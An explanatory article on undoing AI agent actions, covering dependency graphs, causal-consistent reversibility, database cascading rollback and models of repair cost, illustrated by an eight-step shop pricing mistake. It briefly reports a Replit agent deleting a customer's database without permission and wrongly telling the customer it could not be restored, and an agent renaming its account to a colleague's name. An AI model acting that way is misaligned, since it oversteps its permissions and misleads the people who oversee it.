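# Why undoing an early agent action can require unwinding every later action built on it

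## What does it mean to undo an agent's action?

To undo an operation on a computer is to reverse it so that its effects are gone. Text editors and databases have offered undo for decades, and undoing a single operation is fairly simple. Undoing an AI agent's action is harder because the agent works in steps, and later steps often use the results of earlier ones. By the time somebody notices a mistake, the agent may have done a good deal of work that depends on it. Reversing only the mistake leaves that work dependent on something that no longer exists, but reversing the later work too takes more work than an early correction would have.

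Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a working definition of an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Each use of a tool is a tool call. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides tool calls into reads and writes. A read returns a value, which goes into the agent's context, the running text from which the language model picks its next action. The value stays there unchanged, so an agent that has read a price of 100 will keep treating the price as 100 after someone corrects it, unless the agent reads the price again or is told of the change. A write changes something outside the context.

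A trajectory is the ordered list of steps an agent takes in one run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) represents it as an alternating sequence of states, actions and observations (x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁ and so on), where the state covers both the agent and its surroundings. Much of this is shared state, meaning files, records, settings or stored memory that more than one step, agent or person reads or writes.

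A long trajectory can change little outside the agent. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, the agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where a file was. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent, and resetting the agent would not have reversed either of them.

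### A pricing mistake in eight steps

Suppose an agent looks after an online shop and does the following in one run.

| Step | What the agent does | Earlier steps whose results it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imports a supplier's price list and mistakes euros for dollars | none |
| 2 | Sets the catalogue prices from the list | 1 |
| 3 | Writes a discount rule from the catalogue prices | 2 |
| 4 | Replaces the site's logo | none |
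| 5 | Generates invoices from the prices and the discount rule | 2 and 3 |
| 6 | Emails the invoices to customers | 5 |
| 7 | Saves a summary of the prices to its memory | 2 |
| 8 | Orders stock, using the discount rule | 3 |

An item that the supplier lists at €100 enters the shop's records as $100. If the euro is worth $1.10, the recorded price should be $110. The only error is in step 1. The agent uses the numbers it has correctly in every later step, which is partly why the damage is easy to overlook.

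### Four ways of going back

An inverse restores the exact state that existed before a step. For step 2, that means writing back the old catalogue prices, which works only if somebody kept them. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a timeout setting from 30 to 60. The new state contains only the 60, so the system has to record the 30 beforehand. It also has to record whether the setting existed before the change, because if it did not, the inverse is to delete it. Lyu and colleagues build this into their tools. In each reversible tool, a part that runs just before the action saves whatever the inverse will need. For a command that deletes a database, it saves a copy of the database's structure and contents, because nobody could rebuild them from what remains afterwards.

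*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets two conditions for exact restoration beyond having a saved copy. Whoever undoes the action must already be able to write the old state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. By that standard, step 5 can be undone exactly while the invoices are only in the shop's own records, but not once step 6 sends them out.

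An inverse that looks exact can also fail to restore everything. Waghmare and Sufi had Git, a version-control program, save a change in the middle of a merge, then undid it using the documented method. This restored the files and the branch, but not Git's record of the unfinished merge.

When an action has no inverse, a compensating action may suffice. It offsets the earlier action without restoring the exact earlier state. In database research, *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed breaking a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, with compensating transactions to amend the work if the sequence stopped partway. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns a purchase. A refund offsets the sale, but the sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer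 on a mailing list, and store policy determines whether those are reversed. Compensation guarantees only a consistent state, which may differ from the one that would have existed without the sale.

So somebody has to decide what compensation is good enough and know roughly what it will cost. Compensation also leaves the history in place. The shop can follow step 6 with corrected invoices and an apology, but the customers have still seen the first ones. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes an agent system that works through ordinary screen interfaces, similarly treats a cancellation message as offsetting a mistaken notification without erasing it. The system's rollback screen marks the effects it cannot compensate for automatically, so that the user does not mistake a partial reversal for a full one.

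*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) ranks the two methods: apply an inverse if there is one, compensate if there is not, and hand the matter to a person if neither will work. How often each is available depends heavily on the tools. Waghmare and Sufi's registry of 536 tools that agents can call lists 333 as changing nothing, 31 as exactly restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover from and 115 as irreversible. These labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with AI help, and when one of them reviewed a sample, again with AI help, only about half of the ratings matched. The registry's rule is to assume the worst when a tool's effects vary, which probably partly explains why it lists so few tools as restorable or compensable.

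A snapshot restore returns a whole system to a saved earlier state, so nobody needs to know what the agent did in the meantime. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) describes how, in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database without permission. Saved checkpoints made it possible to reverse the deletion, although the agent had told the customer that this was impossible.

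Restoring a snapshot is convenient, but it also discards everything done since the snapshot was taken. Restoring the shop to its state before step 1 would remove both the wrong prices and the new logo. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on text files that an agent had edited and someone else had later edited again. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit every time, whether or not it was related to the agent's.

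A snapshot also can restore only what the system that took it recorded. Claude Code, a coding agent, saves the state of a user's files before each prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rewind does not undo file changes that the agent made through shell commands, most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main one starts), or most changes from outside the session. The user can rewind the files, the conversation or both. If the user rewinds only the files, the agent will still have the wrong prices in its context.

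Even a complete reset of the agent may not help. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and reported that restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A language model made these judgements from written instructions, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

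Cascading selective undo tries to avoid this waste by reversing a step together with the later steps that depend on it, while keeping unrelated later work. In the shop, it would undo the prices, the discount rule and the invoices but keep the logo. Cass and Fernandes (2005), in *Modeling Dependencies for Cascading Selective Undo*, contrast this with the linear undo of most applications, where undoing an early action means undoing everything after it, and with older selective schemes that removed only the chosen action. If a programmer creates a class called "Car" and then gives it a method "fillTank", removing only the first action can leave a method that belongs to no class. Cass and Fernandes therefore extend the undo to dependent actions until what remains makes sense.

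A selective undo still reverses each step with an inverse or a compensation, so it has the same requirements as those methods, and it also needs a reliable account of what each later step used. In tests by Sah and colleagues, success depended on where the later change was made. In 300 trials they changed an agent's setup, made a second, legitimate change, and then tried to undo only the first. Restoring a full snapshot failed all 300 times, as the test's design guaranteed. Restoring only the values that the first change had touched succeeded all 300 times when the second change was in a different part of the setup, but only 159 times, about half, when it altered another item in the same part.

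### How one step comes to rest on another

Database theory precisely defines what it means for operations to touch the same thing. Lyu and colleagues apply this definition to agents, and Jepsen, which tests databases, explains it with the example of two people sharing a kitchen. A later operation can relate to an earlier one in three ways.

A later action can read what an earlier one wrote. For example, a friend sees that you are baking brownies and pours two glasses of milk. Similarly, in the shop, step 2 reads the list from step 1.

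A later action can overwrite what an earlier one wrote. Suppose the shop's owner notices an odd catalogue price after step 2 and types in the correct one by hand. The correction uses nothing from step 1, and anything that reads only the corrected price is free of the mistake. The correction still complicates repair, because restoring all the prices from before step 2 would erase it. If the owner instead raises every price by 5%, each new price is calculated from the old one, so any mistake carries over. Lyu and colleagues call this a read-modify-write.

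A later action can also change something the earlier action has already read, as when you check that there is enough chocolate and the friend then eats some. Database researchers call this an antidependency. Suppose the supplier replaces the price list at the same web address after step 1 has read it. The shop can still delete its imported copy, but if the agent repeats step 1 with the right currency, it will get different prices, so the repaired run will differ from the original in more than the currency.

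All three can be drawn in a single directed graph, which is a set of points joined by one-way arrows. Each point is a step, and an arrow runs from an earlier step to a later one wherever one bears on the other. When several agents work at once, the arrows between agents can form a loop, and Lyu and colleagues devote most of their system to preventing that. When a single agent takes one step at a time, every arrow points forward in time, so no loop can form.

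For undo, the arrows that matter most are those along which a mistake can travel. A later step depends on an earlier one if it used, or was chosen because of, something the earlier step produced or changed. The descendants of a step are all the later steps that depend on it, directly or through other steps. *AquaMend* (2026), on recovery for robots and other embodied agents, has a close formal counterpart, which starts from a belief φᵢ that may be false:

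Dᵢ = {a ∈ A_exec : there is a directed path from φᵢ to a}, Bᵢ = C_R(Dᵢ)

Here A_exec is the set of actions already carried out, Dᵢ is the subset downstream of the belief, and Bᵢ is the amount of recovery work on that subset, including any actions the robot must repeat. Bᵢ may be infinite, which allows for actions that no amount of work will reverse.

In the shop, the only arrow from step 1 goes to step 2. Arrows run from step 2 to steps 3, 5 and 7, from step 3 to steps 5 and 8, and from step 5 to step 6. Following the arrows from step 1 leads to steps 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8, so six of the seven later steps are its descendants. The exception is step 4, which no arrow enters or leaves. Only step 2 uses the supplier's list directly, so someone who looked only for direct uses would miss the other five descendants.

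If the owner notices the wrong currency right after step 1, they can fix it by deleting the list and importing it again. After step 8, the catalogue prices, the discount rule, the invoices and the memory entry also need to be reversed, normally starting from the latest, and the emails and the stock order may be impossible to take back. Most of the work then has to be redone with the right numbers, though the logo should not need to change.

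Errors are often discovered late. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median error entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap before an error became visible was 67% of the run, or more than five steps in an eight-step run. Most of those runs attempted to answer questions and had little shared state to repair, so they are better evidence of when errors surface than of how much work it takes to reverse them.

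Judging each action alone also doesn't show how hard it will be to undo later. Anthropic had its model Claude classify nearly a million tool calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But the sample consisted of isolated calls, so it couldn't show how they combined into sequences. Such a check would have easily passed step 1, because anyone could have deleted the import from the shop's own records a moment later. But the owner cares how much more work it takes to reverse that import after step 8 than right after step 1.

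## Why must the later actions that depend on it be undone first?

An undo is correct if it leaves a state that the system could have reached without the undone action. *Reversible Computation in Cyclic Petri Nets* (2020) gives a similar criterion for future behavior: whatever the system can do after the undo, it could also have done in a run that never included the action. Both criteria allow unrelated later work to stay, but they apply to the whole state, including anything that later steps built on the action.

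Suppose the shop's owner deletes only the supplier's list from step 1. The catalogue still has the prices that step 2 copied from the list. Step 2 would have had nothing to copy without step 1, so the shop could not have ended up in this state if step 1 had been skipped. If the owner instead restores the old catalogue prices first, the shop returns to its state just after step 1, and deleting the list then returns it to its original state.

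Someone could have typed in the same wrong prices by hand. The formal theory rules out such coincidences by treating the record of how each result came about as part of the state.

| Pair of steps | Only the earlier one done | Only the later one done | Both done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (import the list) and 2 (set prices from it) | possible | impossible | possible |
| 1 (import the list) and 4 (replace the logo) | possible | possible | possible |

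Undoing the earlier step of a pair and keeping the later one leaves the shop in the state shown in the table's middle column. It is ordinary for the shop to have a new logo without an imported list, but no run produces prices copied from a list that was never imported.

### A rule from concurrent computing

Computer scientists worked out the general rule for concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once. Bernadet and Lanese (2016) point out in *A Modular Formalization of Reversibility for Concurrent Models and Languages* that always undoing the latest action first doesn't work when actions run at the same time.

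Danos and Krivine proposed an alternative in *Reversible Communicating Systems* (2004). They designed a small formal language whose processes can backtrack, and proved that a process can take back a step exactly when this leads to a causally equivalent past. Roughly, it must be possible to move the step to the end of the history by swapping only steps that did not affect each other. Step 4 of the shop's run can be undone because the agent could just as well have replaced the logo at the end. Step 1 cannot be undone yet, because it affected step 2 and so cannot move past it. Researchers now call this causal-consistent reversibility, and usually define it more simply as the rule that a system may undo any action once it has undone all of that action's consequences.

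A log that records only the order of actions is not enough to apply the rule. *Concurrency, Causality and Conflict via Independence in Reversible Calculi* (Aubert, Cecilia and colleagues, 2026) compares a program that runs two actions, a and b, side by side with one that runs them one after the other. Both can produce the log "a, b". If the actions ran side by side, the system can undo either of them next, but if b had to wait for a, it must undo b first. To tell the cases apart, the formal language gives each executed action a unique key and keeps the keys in the program's state. An agent's trajectory is the same kind of log. It records that the new logo came after the import, but not that the two are independent.

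The rule also applies to an agent that takes one step at a time. In *An Axiomatic Theory for Reversible Computation*, Lanese, Phillips and Ulidowski (2023) note that steps of a single process can also be independent, for instance when it reacts to two events and their order doesn't affect the result.

### The axioms

Lanese and colleagues derive the rule and several related results from a few assumptions, then check those assumptions against eight existing formal systems.

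They assume that every step has an inverse, or backward step. Many agent actions, such as sending the emails in step 6, have none. Lanese and colleagues deliberately leave out irreversible actions because researchers have found it easier to understand the fully reversible case first and then add restrictions.

They also assume that independent steps can be swapped. If the agent could either import the list or replace the logo next, and the two steps are independent, doing both leads to the same state in either order. This assumption is partly a check on which steps people call independent, since two steps aren't independent if swapping them changes the outcome.

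The axiom that backward steps do not conflict is less obvious. Whenever a system could undo either of two steps next, those undos must be independent, so that it can do both in either order. This is the concurrent equivalent of the rule in sequential reversible programming languages that there is only one way back from any state. The axiom fails when different steps lead to the same state and nothing records which of them happened, so the usual remedy is to store more history. *Reversing Place Transition Nets* (Melgratti, Mezzina and Ulidowski, 2020) gives an example in which a token could have reached its final place by either of two routes, and a naive undo can send it back along the wrong one. Similarly, a catalogue price of $100 might have come from step 2 or from an employee typing it in, and the right undo depends on which.

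Finally, every process has a finite past, so undoing must eventually stop. This rules out, for example, a step that leads from a state back to the same state without leaving a trace. The problem can be solved by counting how many times the step is repeated.

These axioms imply that any state a run can reach with undoing can also be reached by forward steps alone. Suppose a backward step comes directly after a forward one. If it undoes that forward step, both can be deleted. Otherwise, after the forward step, the system could have undone either that step or the one it actually undid. Since backward steps do not conflict, those two undos are independent, and the run could have taken its backward step before the forward one. Repeating this moves all the remaining backward steps to the beginning of the run. But there is nothing to undo at the start of a run, so no backward steps can remain, which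 leaves a forward-only run to the same final state.

Assuming one more technical axiom, Lanese and colleagues show that such rearrangements never change the net number of times a step occurs, counting each undo as minus one. An undone step has a net count of zero, so the forward-only run does not contain it. The system could therefore have reached the final state without the undone step, as a correct undo requires.

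### Causal consistency is not causal safety

The field's best-known theorem, causal consistency, says that if two runs start in the same state and end in the same state, one can turn either run into the other by swapping independent steps and by adding or deleting a step together with its own undo. Since the state includes the history, the history must be detailed enough to distinguish runs that differ in any other way. This is a different claim from the rule, because it doesn't directly settle which step the system may undo next.

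Lanese and colleagues therefore define two further properties. Causal safety means the system cannot reverse an action until it has reversed everything the action caused. Causal liveness means it can reverse actions in any order that causal safety permits, not only latest first. In the shop example, the owner cannot delete the list while the prices copied from it remain, because of causal safety, but can undo step 1 without touching the logo, because of causal liveness.

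Neither safety nor liveness follows from causal consistency alone. Lanese and colleagues construct a small causally consistent system in which, after actions a, b and c happen in that order, a cannot be undone, even though the system defines undoing a as independent of both b and c. They also construct the opposite case, a square of four states with two routes between opposite corners and no independent steps. This system has both safety and liveness, but it is not causally consistent because neither route can be turned into the other. Most practical formal systems satisfy enough axioms to have all three properties. Still, a justification for an order of undoing should rest on safety and liveness rather than on the more famous causal consistency theorem.

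A causally safe formal system has no backward step that would undo an action too early, but the shop's software lets anyone delete the list at any time. In the theory's terms, deleting it after step 2 is a new action that only looks like an undo, because undoing the import has to restore the state before the import, when the catalogue had its old prices. The person repairing the run has to know not to delete the list yet.

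### Time order and dependency order

Undoing actions from latest to earliest always satisfies the rule, because an action can depend only on earlier ones. But it is wasteful, since reaching step 1 means reversing all eight steps, including the logo, which doesn't depend on step 1.

To undo steps in dependency order, the owner repeatedly reverses a step that no remaining step depends on. After step 8, they could start with step 4, 6, 7 or 8, assuming for now that the emails and the stock order can be taken back. To remove step 1, they must reverse it and its descendants, which they can do in 15 different orders. Every order ends with step 2 and then step 1. None includes step 4, because the rule covers only a step's descendants, not everything that happened later.

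*Fine-grained Causal Reversibility for Asynchronous Channel-based Programming* (Oguchi, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the difference can matter in debugging. In its example program, one process keeps sending 0 and another keeps sending 1 through a shared queue, and a third divides 2 by each number it receives. The program fails when a 0 arrives. Stepping back in time order would also reverse any number of harmless 1s.

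The queue makes this harder because messages leave it in the order they entered, so each seems to depend on the ones ahead of it. Oguchi and colleagues give every message a key and let the system reorder independent messages. They prove that the program could have reached any resulting process state by running forward. A rollback then reverses only what it has to. A recorded dependency may therefore come only from how the system stored the data, and treating it as real makes the undo larger than necessary.

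### Cascading rollback in databases

Databases have a similar rule. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that the database treats as a single unit. It ends by committing, which makes its changes permanent, or by aborting, which reverses them. Transactions often overlap, and the order in which their operations run is called a schedule. In the schedule below, transaction T1 changes a price and transaction T2 writes an invoice.

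| Moment | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | writes a price of $100 | |
| 2 | | reads the price of $100 |
| 3 | | writes an invoice for $100 |
| 4 | aborts | |
| 5 | | must abort as well |

When T1 aborts, the database treats the $100 price as if it had never been written, so the invoice based on it must be undone too. This is called a cascading rollback, and it can continue if a third transaction has read the invoice. If T2 commits before T1 aborts, the problem is worse because the database can no longer roll T2 back. A schedule is recoverable if each transaction commits only after every transaction whose changes it read has committed. This ensures that the database can still roll back dependent transactions when it needs to, but it doesn't prevent cascades. To prevent them, databases usually don't let one transaction read another's uncommitted data. T2 would then have to wait for T1 to finish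 or use the last committed price.

This protection ends when T1 commits, and an agent's steps tend to commit early. If each tool call is its own transaction, step 1 commits as soon as the import finishes. The database then lets step 2 read the imported list because it is committed, even though its currency may be wrong. When the owner notices the mistake after step 8, there is no open transaction to abort. The database doesn't search for later transactions that read the list, so someone has to work through the cascade by hand.

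The agent could instead run all eight steps as one transaction and commit only at the end, which would help if somebody found the mistake before then. But step 2 would still use the wrong list, because a transaction can read its own uncommitted changes. Aborting would discard the logo along with the prices, and it would not bring back the emails, which are outside the database. Other users might also have to wait for the run to finish, the sort of problem that led Garcia-Molina and Salem to propose splitting up long transactions.

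### When a later step can stay

The rule is stricter than the test for a correct undo, so it sometimes requires first undoing a later step that could stay.

Sometimes a later overwrite makes undoing unnecessary. Suppose that after step 2, a weekly job sets one item's price from the shop's own cost records, without reading the existing price. Strictly, the two writes are not independent, because swapping them would leave a different final price. By the rule, the owner should undo the job, undo step 2 and run the job again. But this would only produce the price already there, so the owner can leave that item alone. Anything that read the wrong price before the job ran, such as a discount rule, still needs repair.

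The case is less clear-cut if the owner typed in the new price because the old one looked odd. The mistake prompted the correction, so the correction is a descendant of step 1. The corrected price can still stay, because the owner could have set it anyway. Under this test, a state can stay if it could have come about without the mistake, even if it wouldn't have.

A later step may not need to be undone if something other than the early action also supports it. *Reversible Computations are Computations* (Aubert and Krivine, 2025) describes three events, a, b and c, where c can happen once at least one of a and b has happened. If all three have happened, removing a leaves b and c, which the system could have reached without a. In the shop, suppose the agent orders stock if the discount rule predicts extra demand or if warehouse stock falls below a set minimum, and both are true at step 8. The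 order can then stand if the discount rule is undone, provided that the agent would have ordered the same quantity without it.

This exception violates the axiom that backward steps do not conflict. With all three events in place, the system can undo either a or b, but it cannot undo both and keep c. So if the warehouse figure turns out to be wrong too, somebody has to cancel the order before correcting the figure. Some formal models, including the one in *Transition Systems from Causal Reversible Bundle Event Structures* (Gribovskaya and Virbitskaite, 2026), avoid this difficulty by requiring an event's alternative causes to exclude one another, so that only one can occur in each run.

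One of their examples shows how support can look independent when it isn't. Event c needs a or b, d needs c, and b needs d. The system runs a, c and d, then undoes a too early, while c is still in place. It can now run b, so that b supports c, c supports d, and d supports b. Every event then has a cause present, but none of them could have happened without a. Somebody checking the shop's prices could make the same mistake with step 7. The agent's memory matches the catalogue and may look like a second source, but the agent copied those figures from the catalogue.

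Finally, some systems undo a cause but keep its effects. A catalyst, for example, can attach to a molecule, help it form a new bond and then detach, leaving the bond in place. *Reversible Computation in Petri Nets* (2021) calls this out-of-causal-order reversal and notes that it plays a part in biochemical reactions and long-running transactions. It considers three actions, the third of which depends on the other two. Undoing the most recent action first allows only one order, undoing dependent actions first allows two, and out-of-causal-order reversal allows all six. Out-of-causal-order reversal can also leave the system in states that no forward run could reach, which is sometimes the purpose.

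Agents do something similar whenever they download a temporary file, take what they need from it and delete it. If the supplier's list had been correct, deleting it after step 2 would have been routine cleanup, because the catalogue no longer needs it. But the owner is undoing step 1 because the list's prices are in the wrong currency, and step 2 put those prices in the catalogue. Deleting only the list would leave products on sale at the wrong prices and make it harder to find out where those prices came from.

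## Does the cost of undoing grow faster than the length of the run?

A simple objection is that the work of undoing a run grows only in proportion to its length. Suppose each step uses the one before it and takes one unit of work to undo. Undoing a chain of eight steps then takes eight units, the same as undoing two separate chains of four. Working backward in the right order doesn't make any step harder to reverse, so splitting the run doesn't reduce the total work.

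The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that both short chains need undoing from the start. Suppose instead that only the second step is a mistake. In the chain of eight, the owner has to undo seven steps. With two chains of four, they undo three steps in the first and leave the second alone. The agent did the four extra steps in the long chain correctly, but they have to be undone because they used the results of the mistake.

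### Superadditive and superlinear costs

Let f(n) be the expected cost of repairing a run of n steps. The cost is superadditive if, for any m and n,

f(m + n) ≥ f(m) + f(n)

Repairing one long run takes at least as much work as repairing two shorter runs with the same total number of steps. If the two amounts are always equal, the work is additive. The comparison is fair only if neither shorter run uses the other's results.

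A cost grows superlinearly if the average cost per step, f(n)/n, rises without limit. A cost can be superadditive without growing superlinearly, and vice versa. A chain of n steps has n − 1 links, and joining two chains adds one more, so the number of links is superadditive. But it doesn't grow superlinearly, because there is never more than one link per step. A repair cost of n² + 100 grows superlinearly but isn't superadditive. Repairing one run of ten steps costs 200, while repairing two runs of five costs 250, because each repair includes the fixed 100.

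The three models below use invented numbers for illustration. They differ in what the owner has to do about the work that came after a mistake.

### A chain of steps with one check at the end

Suppose each step uses the one before it and is wrong with probability p, and nobody looks for errors until the run is over. The owner then finds the first wrong step and undoes it and everything after it. Step k can stay only if steps 1 to k are all correct, which has probability (1−p)ᵏ. The expected number of steps to undo is therefore

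f(n) = Σ [1 − (1−p)ᵏ], summed from k = 1 to n

The terms rise with k, because a longer stretch of work is more likely to contain an error. In a run of m + n steps, the first m terms add up to f(m). The remaining n terms are each at least as large as the matching term in f(n), so f is superadditive, meaning f(m + n) is at least f(m) + f(n).

If 1% of steps are wrong, the owner of a 100-step run can expect to undo 37.2 steps. With two independent runs of 50 steps, the expected total is 21.8, and with ten independent runs of 10 steps, it is 5.3. The agent makes the same number of errors on average in all three cases.

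The excess has an exact formula:

f(m + n) − f(m) − f(n) = [1 − (1−p)ᵐ] × [(1−p)/p] × [1 − (1−p)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of an error in the first part of the run. The product of the other two is the expected number of correct steps in the second part before its first error. For two halves of 50 steps, the excess is 0.395 × 39.1, or about 15.4 steps. So the whole excess is good work that the owner undoes because of an earlier mistake.

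| Length of run | Expected steps to undo | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 50 | 10.9 | 22% |
| 100 | 37.2 | 37% |
| 200 | 114.3 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 901.0 | 90% |

Lengthening a run from 50 steps to 100 multiplies the work of undoing, f(n), by 3.4. This is close to quadratic growth, where doubling the length would multiply the work by four. Going from 1,000 steps to 2,000 multiplies it by only 2.1. Growth slows because the owner can't undo more steps than the run contains, so f(n) can't exceed n. Once a run is long enough that an early error is almost certain, each further step adds about one to f(n).

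Splitting a run can also increase the total repair time if every repair includes a fixed amount of time, such as the time somebody needs to read through the log. At a 1% error rate per step, ten runs of 10 steps need 0.96 repairs on average, against 0.63 for one run of 100, since a single repair can deal with several errors in the same run. Splitting still saves time on average as long as the fixed time is less than the time needed to undo (1−p)/p steps, where p is the error rate. This is the average number of correct steps before an error, which is 99 at a 1% error rate and 9 at 10%.

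### How realistic is the chain model?

The argument doesn't depend on a constant error rate. The chance that something has gone wrong by step k can't fall as k rises, whatever the pattern of errors, so the cost is superadditive whenever a short run behaves like the opening of a long one. The size of the excess does depend on the pattern. If agents made mistakes only in the first step, the excess would be zero, because every separate run would also have a risky first step.

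Researchers have not settled whether real error rates are constant. Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's risk of failure might be constant for each minute the task would take a person. If so, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person one day would have a 25% chance of completing one that takes two days. Later analyses concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on.

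Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the data behind those analyses can't establish this. The usual curve plots success against task length, with each task measured at a single length. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the combined risk can appear to fall even when it is constant within every task. Zhao instead looks at how often two runs of the same task both succeed. In the older of two data releases from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, this test gave evidence against a constant or falling risk for all five leading models. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human task times. The test also relies on assumptions that can't be checked with these data, including one similar to the assumption that a short run behaves like the start of a long one.

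Some evidence casts doubt on that assumption. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, DeepSeek V3's early failure rate rose from 2% on short tasks to 11% on very long ones. If long tasks go wrong sooner, a long run will take more work to repair than the chain model predicts. The paper also suggests that errors cluster, because an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. Clustering alone doesn't add work in the chain model, since the owner undoes everything after the first error anyway.

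Assuming that every error lasts until the end of a run is probably too pessimistic. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs by command-line coding agents using models from 2025. Of the successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error. The 1,184 failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. In those runs, the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, and its first visible sign appeared at around step 16. Taking these medians at face value, an owner who stopped the run at the first visible sign would have about 10 steps to undo, compared with 21 at the end.

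Noticing a problem isn't enough, though. In 29 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or tool flagged a problem. None of the responses fully removed the mistaken information. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the error.

### When steps use only some of the earlier work

In a chain, every later step depends on every earlier one, but real runs have fewer dependencies. In the shop, replacing the logo had nothing to do with the prices. Janson's *The number of descendants in a random directed acyclic graph* (2023) describes a random graph model that allows for this. Items arrive one at a time, and each new item links to d earlier items chosen at random. Here the items are steps, and a link means that the new step uses the earlier one's result.

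Suppose each new step uses one earlier step, chosen at random. Thechance that the new step depends on step i, directly or indirectly, is then the share of existing steps that are step i or its descendants. That share is 1/i when step i is taken, and on average it stays there. For step 10, the average share is 10% whether the run has 100 steps or 1,000.

If each new step uses two earlier steps, it joins the group if either of them is already in it, which has probability 2x − x². This is more than x, so the share tends to grow. A mean-field approximation, which ignores chance variation and follows the average, gives

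x = n / (n + i(i − 1))

Undoing step 10 affects 53% of a 100-step run and 92% of a 1,000-step run. So when steps combine results from different parts of the run, an early mistake can spread to most of the later work, even though each step uses only two earlier ones.

The approximation is somewhat high. Burghart (2026) derives the exact distribution in *Ancestries in random d-DAGs*, and the average group for step 10 is about 44% of a 100-step run and 82% of a 1,000-step run. The group's size depends a lot on whether the steps just after step 10 happen to use it, because if they don't, later steps have fewer ways to come to depend on it. In a 100-step run, the group contains 20 steps or fewer about one time in five, and more than half the run over two times in five.

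In Burghart's results, the position of the error also matters a great deal. With two links per step, a mistake halfway through a very long run affects about four steps on average, including the mistaken step, however long the run is. But almost all later steps depend on any step whose number is far below the square root of the run's length, so the early errors in the studies above are the ones that require the most undoing.

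The average over all positions is a fairer test of growth. Burghart's formulas imply that with two links per step, undoing one error at a random position in a long run of n steps means undoing about 1.4√n steps. The other rows come from direct counting.

| What each step uses | Average steps to undo, run of 100 | Average steps to undo, run of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing earlier | 1 | 1 |
| One random earlier step | 5.2 | 7.5 |
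| Two random earlier steps | about 13 | about 44 |
| The step just before it | 50.5 | 500.5 |

These figures are for a single error. A run ten times longer also has about ten times as many errors, so while errors are rare, the expected number of steps to undo is roughly the number of errors times the figure in the table. This total grows in proportion to the length of the run in the first row and faster than that in the others, though only slightly faster when each step uses one random earlier step. As errors accumulate, some later steps depend on more than one of them. The owner has to undo each of those steps only once, so the limit of n steps applies again.

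Measurements of real runs fall between these cases. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label which earlier turns each turn depended on. For tasks with under 25,000 tokens of context (a token is a short piece of text), the dependency graph averaged 7 levels deep, with 1.3 calls per level. For tasks with over 100,000 tokens, it averaged 23 levels, with 2.7 calls per level. Multiplying these averages suggests that the longer runs had about seven times as many calls but were only about three times as deep. Longer runs therefore contain longer chains of dependent calls, but also more separate lines of work, and an error in one line needn't affect the others. In 36% of cases, the agent never used a tool's output.

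The distance between a step and the earlier steps it draws on also varies with the kind of work. *GRADE* (2026) found a median distance of two to four steps in coding and web tasks. In tau-bench, a test in which agents read and change database records, the median was 14.5, and 76% of links spanned at least ten steps. Short links don't necessarily limit the damage, because many in a row make a long chain. *GRADE* inferred the links from which files and records the agent accessed, so some may not reflect real use.

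### When the owner keeps the later work

So far the owner has discarded everything that depended on a mistake. They could instead keep the later work and correct it where necessary. Suppose checking and correcting a step costs one unit, and any two steps that touched the same shared state may also need reconciling with each other. For example, the owner might correct the catalogue prices and the discount rule separately, then find that the two together give some customers too large a discount. If reconciling costs r units per pair on average, the total is

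n + r·n(n − 1)/2

because n steps form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With r = 0.1, a run of 100 steps costs 595 units, while two independent runs of 50 cost 345. The difference of 250 comes entirely from the 2,500 pairs with one step in each half.

The number of steps no longer limits the work of undoing, because a long run has many more pairs of steps than steps. The average work per step is 1 + r(n − 1)/2, which grows as the run gets longer.

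But an owner who can start over wouldn't always choose to reconcile. If each step costs one unit to undo and one to redo, starting over on a 100-step run would cost about 200 units. With r = 0.1, starting over costs less than reconciling once the run exceeds 21 steps, and its cost grows only in proportion to the run's length. So the cost of undoing keeps growing faster than the run only if starting over isn't possible, for instance because customers already have their invoices or other people have added work of their own.

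*The Dangers of Replication and a Solution* (Gray, Helland and colleagues, 1996) describes a similar pattern in databases whose copies accept changes while disconnected and exchange them later. The longer a copy is offline, the more changes it has to send and receive. The chance that the two sets of changes overlap is roughly proportional to the product of their sizes, so doubling the time offline makes a conflict about four times as likely, as long as conflicts are rare.

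Their formula also divides by the size of the database. This points to a weakness in the pairwise model, which assumes that r stays constant. If an agent works on more files as its run gets longer, any two steps are less likely to touch the same one. If r falls in proportion to 1/n, the work of undoing per step stays flat. Gray and colleagues also note that changes need no reconciliation if they all give the same result in any order.

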